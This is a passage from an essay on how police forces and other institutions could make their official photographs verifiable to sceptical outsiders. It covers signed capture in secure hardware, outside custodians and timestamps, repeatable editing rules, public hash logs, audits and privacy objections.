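A court has to reach a decision even when the evidence is weak. The burden of proof determines who loses if the jurors remain unsure, and the matter is closed after the appeals. The public has no burden of proof and no deadline, so people who distrust the police can go on doubting a photograph that a judge admitted years ago. They could be right, because the judge may have decided only that a reasonable jury could find it genuine.

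Courts also hear evidence that outsiders rarely see in full. The Iowa jurors could assess the victim's description of her room by watching her testify and answer questions. Someone who reads online that police never found the recording device may find the conviction less convincing. Outsiders would probably also be less convinced than the court if it accepted the force's signed camera file after two days of expert testimony, and the evening news reported only that the police had been cleared. Someone who already thinks the police lie has no reason to treat the signature as independent, and would also have to trust the expert who explained it.

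The public can be satisfied by proof that a court would not accept. Anyone could see within an hour, without an expert or sworn statement, that the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong differed from Kristi Noem's. A user who posts a detector's score of 96.9% can convince thousands of people, though a judge might well refuse to show that score to a jury. Most viewers would prefer the sharpened video in *Puloka* to the blurry original because the clearer picture looks like better evidence.

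The White House's defence that its picture was a meme may work with supporters, who can enjoy it without believing it. In court, a lawyer who offered the picture as a photograph of the arrest would need a witness to testify that Levy Armstrong was crying.

But a court may never examine the arrest photograph. Whether the man wept has no bearing on his guilt, so the prosecution may have no use for the picture, and a judge could exclude it as prejudicial without asking whether it was genuine. The man might plead guilty, or prosecutors might drop the case, as they did with the person the Texas informant's false evidence had incriminated. The case would then end without a ruling on the picture, and anyone still arguing about it would have only what the force and the neighbour chose to publish.

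## What an institution would have to do for its images to be verifiable

If the arrest case ends without a ruling on the picture, the man's lawyer can check it only against whatever the police force had in place before the man complained. A signature is a good defence against outsiders who forge pictures in the force's name, because they don't have its key. But the press officer who changed the face has the key, or works beside someone who does. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its British counterpart warn that organisations that sign their own records are "unlikely to see improvements in the trust of their content". To guard against its own staff, the force needs outsiders to hold evidence that the force cannot change.

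### Capture

An attacker could put a genuine signature on a picture the camera never took, either by copying the phone's private key or by getting another program to use it. Young and colleagues write that most devices have hardware that stops the key from being copied but offer little protection against its misuse. On an ordinary office computer, anyone with administrator rights can modify the program that writes the manifest. Current Android phones and iPhones are safer because they shield an app from other apps and even from the phone's owner, and they can confirm cryptographically that the genuine app is running. The force should therefore sign the photograph on the phone as the officer takes it, not later on an office computer.

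Some police cameras already work this way. Axis Communications' *Signed video for body worn cameras ensures authenticity of video evidence* describes cameras that add a signed checksum to the video as they record, using a key stored in a tamper-protected chip. Axis, which makes the cameras, says that anyone can trace the footage to one camera and that the officer wearing it cannot share the footage directly from the device. ONVIF, which sets standards for networked security cameras, has begun working with C2PA, according to Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025), so verification tools may eventually read such footage too.

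Staff routines matter as well as hardware. Under the *Digital Imaging and Multimedia Procedure v3.0* (2021), the guidance for British police, staff should check a device's date and time before using it and record any error.

Secure hardware doesn't stop an institution from choosing a misleading picture. If a police officer takes eight pictures of a man and the force publishes the one in which he blinks and seems to be crying, nobody has altered anything. The force should sign all eight and keep the seven it doesn't publish.

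### Custody

Somebody could replace the original file between the arrest and the dispute. British police already have rules against this. A force sets aside one definitive copy, called the Master, in the format the camera first recorded. Staff may use the Master only to make further copies or to satisfy a court, and the audit trail should include a hash taken on receipt. A storage system that compresses files on arrival cannot hold Masters.

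These rules work fairly well in court, where a lawyer can question whoever kept the log. They leave two gaps for an outside sceptic, because the force writes the audit trail itself and designates the Master once the file is under police control, which may be hours after the officer took the picture. The Canadian and British agencies consider such internal systems largely unusable for convincing the public, because they depend on employees keeping one another honest.

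The force could close both gaps by having the phone send a hash to an outside time-stamping service within minutes, and a copy of the file to a custodian the force doesn't control, such as a court registry or a public archive. The custodian needs the file itself because nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash. If the force lost the only copy, the lawyer could use the hash to show that a file had existed, but not that the man in it was calm.

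Human rights investigators have stored images with an outside party for a decade. The International Bar Association launched the eyeWitness to Atrocities app in 2015. The app calculates a hash when someone takes a picture and another when they upload it, and compares the two. The legal information company LexisNexis stores the encrypted file, and the system records who opens it and when. By June 2025 people had captured more than 85,000 photographs, videos and recordings with the app, according to the association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* (2025).

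A court in the Democratic Republic of Congo accepted eyeWitness footage in a 2018 case that ended in the conviction of two commanders. According to *Mass atrocities?*, the footage's role in the verdict was unclear because the full written judgment was not yet available. Wendy Betts, then the director of eyeWitness, said in TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* that documenting a crime is wasted effort "if the rest of the chain is not watertight".

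The app's users want outsiders to have their pictures, but a police force might not, because some of its pictures could embarrass it. The force's pictures therefore have to upload automatically, before anyone has looked at them.

SWGDE's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery* (2024), a draft that SWGDE's *Current Documents* has listed as current since March 2025, recommends settling a third-party custodian's obligations in a contract before handing over files. It also calls for a way to demonstrate a file's integrity without relying on the company storing it. A hash held by the force, the custodian and the time-stamping service would do this, because anyone with the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the held copies.

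### Editing

ASTM International's *ASTM E2825-21* (2021), a standard for forensic image processing, requires examiners to preserve the original image and process only a copy. The British guidance adds that the audit trail should be detailed enough for a similarly trained person to repeat the processing.

The lawyer can use that second rule as a strong test of official images. He repeats the listed edits on the camera file and subtracts the result from the published picture. If more than faint compression noise remains, the list is incomplete.

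The test requires the force to define permitted changes in advance. A reasonable list would include cropping, uniform changes to brightness and colour, and blurring the face of a bystander or an undercover officer, with a note in the caption. The force should ban the use of generative tools on its records, even for a job as small as adding a badge, which was all the Westbrook police wanted to do. These tools usually produce different output on each run, so nobody could repeat the edit exactly.

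Blurring needs a separate check because outsiders cannot see what the blur covers. The custodian, who has the original, could confirm that the force blurred only the face it listed.

A signed record of edits is useful, but the comparison is needed to catch a dishonest editor, because checking a signature cannot "reveal events that were never recorded" (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026).

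### Publication

Once the force has an audience, forgers become a serious threat, which it can counter by signing everything it publishes in its own name. *Content Credentials: Strengthening Multimedia Integrity in the Generative AI Era* (US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners, 2025) points out that a fake is harder to pass off as the work of someone who always signs.

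Since social networks strip credentials, each post should also link to a public page on the force's website. That page would hold the signed picture, the list of edits, the timestamp and the camera file. If the force has to withhold the camera file, the page would give its hash and the reason for withholding it. The American agency and its partners recommend a read-only store of originals so that people can look up a picture that has lost its metadata.

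The Canadian and British agencies set a lower minimum, a record that goes back to the publication date, though they consider a record going back to the creation of the source material ideal. The minimum would not help the lawyer, because the press officer changed the face before publication.

The force might also watermark the picture so that viewers can trace copies back to the page. SWGDE advises against watermarking evidence because the mark can obscure what the picture shows, so the force should mark only the published copy.

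Withdrawing a picture is harder than signing one. If the force admits its mistake and replaces the weeping version, copies of the old file still carry a valid signature. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) explains why no improvement to the signature can fix this. A checking tool that relies only on things fixed at publication, such as the image and a key, has the same inputs before and after the withdrawal, so it gives the same answer. To detect the withdrawal, it also needs a live record that the issuer updates. For a picture with three official versions, that record needs only two bits to show which one is current or that none is.

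### Upkeep

A record that passes every check today may fail next year, as Arizona's did. Besides the 22 months for election records, Golaszewski and colleagues list other American retention periods, including 25 months for some financial records and two years for political advertisements. The Canadian and British agencies consider recorded testimony that people may need to verify more than 25 years later. By then, the companies that issued the certificates and hosted the files may no longer exist.

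The force should therefore test its archive on a schedule. Staff would check stored pictures with at least two tools, with revocation checks switched on, and add new timestamps before the old certificates expire. C2PA provides a time-stamp manifest for this purpose, separate from the manifests that record edits. Staff would also recalculate each file's hash to confirm that the file had not changed, which OSAC's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Management* (2024) calls fixity checking.

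If someone steals the signing key, the force has to revoke the certificate and announce it at once. Timestamps added promptly by an outside party limit the damage, because they show which signatures predate the theft.

SWGDE recommends against relying on proprietary software to verify files, because examiners may be unable to see how the software stores them and its maker may go out of business. A plain list of hashes, kept in several places, would still be usable if any one product, or C2PA itself, were discontinued.

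### How a public log exposes a swapped file

An append-only log is a list that its operator can add to but cannot secretly change. Web security already relies on such logs. *Right to History* (2026) describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that have recorded billions of website certificates. A log for official photographs would record each file's hash and the time, but not the picture.

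The log's design makes tampering visible. Suppose the force logs eight photographs. A program hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until the eight hashes become four, then two, then a single hash called the root. If anyone changes a photograph, its hash changes, and so does every hash above it, up to the root. To prove that the arrest photograph is in the log, the force gives the lawyer three other hashes, which let him recalculate the root without learning anything about the other seven photographs.

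Doubling the number of photographs adds only one hash to this proof. *Right to History* cites research in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was three kilobytes.

Suppose the phone logs the calm picture at 14:03, and a week later the force presents the weeping version as the original camera file. The hash of that version won't match the 14:03 entry. The force could rewrite the entry, but that would change the log's root, and anyone who had saved the old root would notice. If the force deleted the calm picture instead, the entry would remain, and the lawyer could demand the missing file. The National Security Agency and its partners acknowledge that Content Credentials alone don't protect against someone removing a picture from an archive.

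The weak point is a dishonest operator who shows the lawyer one version of the log and journalists another. The lawyer and journalists can catch this by comparing the log's root hashes, so newspapers, archives or bar associations have to save and compare these regularly. A product based on sound mathematics can also still be flawed. *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (2026) describes these hash trees as background to an attack on a commercial service that issued digital certificates.

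A log cannot show whether a scene was staged. If the officers walk the man down the steps a second time for the camera, the phone will log an unaltered picture and every later check will succeed. A log also cannot detect changes made to a file before its hash was logged, so the phone should create the entry automatically. If an officer bypasses the log by using a private phone, the only clue is the missing entry, and that means something only if the force has promised to log every picture it publishes.

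Outsiders can do part of this work without the institution's help. Stanford's Starling Lab archived police body-camera videos of the beating of Tyre Nichols that the city of Memphis had posted online. As *Narrative Watch* describes, the lab hashed and signed the files, stored them on networks that no one company runs, and registered them on several public blockchains. If the city later replaced a video, anyone could show that it had. But the lab could not protect the footage when it was recorded, so its record begins with what the city chose to post.

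In the same project, ten experts interpreted body-camera footage from three cities and often couldn't agree on whether people were armed or had obeyed commands.

### Who should run the log

A police force cannot credibly run the only log of its own pictures. *The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes a shared log for camera images, run by press-freedom groups and fact-checking networks. It would exclude Reuters and the BBC because organisations that produce pictures have an interest in the results. The same reasoning would exclude police forces. The design assumes that attackers may control up to a third of the log's operators.

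So far Ryan has built only a prototype, on a small hobbyist computer with a camera sensor. His claim that verification survives all social media processing also looks too strong, because the log stores an exact hash of the pixels and compression changes them. Someone with only the posted copy would still need the force's public page to find the matching file.

A blockchain, which Ryan uses, is one way to share control among operators. The Canadian and British agencies list it as an option but warn that long-lasting ledgers can be expensive and are at an early stage. An ordinary log with several independent organisations saving its roots would probably be enough for a police force.

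### Release, audits and penalties

The custodian should have a duty to show the original to the person in the picture, or that person's lawyer, within a few days of a challenge. If the police force objects, a judge should decide, because a custodian is of little use to the lawyer if the force controls when he may see the file. Current practice is often much slower. *Narrative Watch* found that records requests to cities were costly and slow, and reports that the civil rights lawyer Benjamin Crump said many American states delay the release of police video.

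Auditors can check whether an institution follows its own rules. The Minnesota Security Consortium audited the body-camera system of a Minnesota state agency, the Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, under a state law on such cameras. The consortium describes itself as independent because it doesn't operate the system or normally have access to it. The bureau opened its administrative account for the audit. For official photographs, the auditor could pick fifty published pictures at random and ask the custodian for the originals. Golaszewski and colleagues also want independent security audits of the certified products.

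Penalties work best when they don't require proof of what the press officer intended. A regulator can easily establish that the force published a picture with no log entry, or that the original never arrived. Either failure could lead to a fine, and a court could presume that the picture was altered until the force showed otherwise. Without some consequence, a force with something to hide could accept the embarrassment of a missing file.

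| Step | Safeguard | Does it stop an impostor? | Does it stop the force itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Key in secure hardware | Yes, unless the hardware has a flaw | Partly; officers can still stage the scene |
| Custody | Outside timestamp and outside copy | Not needed | Yes, for changes made after the upload |
| Editing | Short list of permitted, repeatable edits | No | Yes, if outsiders can get the original |
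| Publication | Organisational signature and public page | Yes | No |
| Upkeep | Revocation checks, renewed timestamps | Yes, if someone reports the stolen key | No |
| Public log | Saved roots that outsiders compare | Partly; a forgery would have no entry | Yes, for swapped or deleted files |
| Release and penalties | Custodian's duty to show the original | Not needed | Yes, if a court or regulator enforces it |

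Few institutions will volunteer to make their images verifiable. The White House, which called its altered arrest photograph a meme, has shown no interest in letting outsiders check its pictures. Legislators could require it, but news agencies have some leverage without a new law. They withdrew the Kensington Palace photograph within a day, and they could refuse to distribute any official picture unless they had seen the camera file.

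### Objections

Signed records can expose the people who take pictures, and World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own harms assessment includes possible misuse by states. The police can sign as an organisation and keep the officer's name in the custodian's file, but witnesses need anonymity. In Ryan's design, groups of more than a thousand cameras share encryption keys, so the people handling the records cannot single out one device. The Canadian and British agencies accept that anonymity weakens the record and suggest that a trusted organisation, such as a newspaper, vouch for the picture instead.

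Releasing originals raises a harder privacy problem, because the people in the picture did not choose to be there. A camera file may show a child at a window who was cropped out of the published image. In such cases, the force has good reason to put only the hash on the public page and show the file privately to the lawyer, but not to withhold the file from everyone.

A second worry is that as credentials spread, the public may come to distrust pictures that lack them, including those taken by people without signing cameras. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines platforms favouring pictures with a verified origin. The neighbour's phone video would then lose credibility when the lawyer needs it.

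The best reply is to place the duty on institutions alone. A police force that has promised to sign and log its photographs has to explain a missing record, but the neighbour doesn't, having made no such promise. Young and colleagues also want secure capture to be widely available, including where internet access is unreliable, which would help witnesses who want a record.

Some of the strongest advocates of signed images sell the technology. Ibrahim (2026), head of public affairs at the image authentication company Truepic, argues in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that AI systems should make important decisions based only on verifiably authentic pictures. He is right that fraud is a problem, and he concedes that authentication is no cure-all. But a general rule like this would create customers for his company and exclude unsigned evidence, such as a neighbour's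 video.

If forces depended on a few suppliers, those suppliers would also gain power over what counts as proof. Ryan makes this argument against C2PA, whose members are mostly companies, although he is promoting his own rival standard. Forces can reduce the risk by insisting on open file formats, keeping hashes that any computer can check, and choosing a custodian that doesn't also sell them cameras.

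Cost is the most practical objection. The Canadian and British agencies warn that the technology may soon become obsolete, that organisations will have to change how they work, and that other ways of earning trust may be a better use of money. Storage is a small part of the expense. Ryan aims to run a log that handles a million pictures a day for about $100 a month per computer. People's time costs far more. Reviewers have spent over 55,000 hours on the 85,000 or so items captured with eyeWitness, or nearly 40 minutes each.

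But a force needs a reviewer only for the few pictures that someone disputes. The agencies suggest starting with critical content, which for the police would mean photographs of identifiable people under arrest. A small force could begin without buying any cameras, by hashing each original on the day of the arrest, getting an outside timestamp, leaving a copy with the local court, and publishing the camera file beside the edited picture whenever privacy allowed. The Westbrook police took only the last of these steps, after their picture had been disputed, and it was enough to end the dispute.
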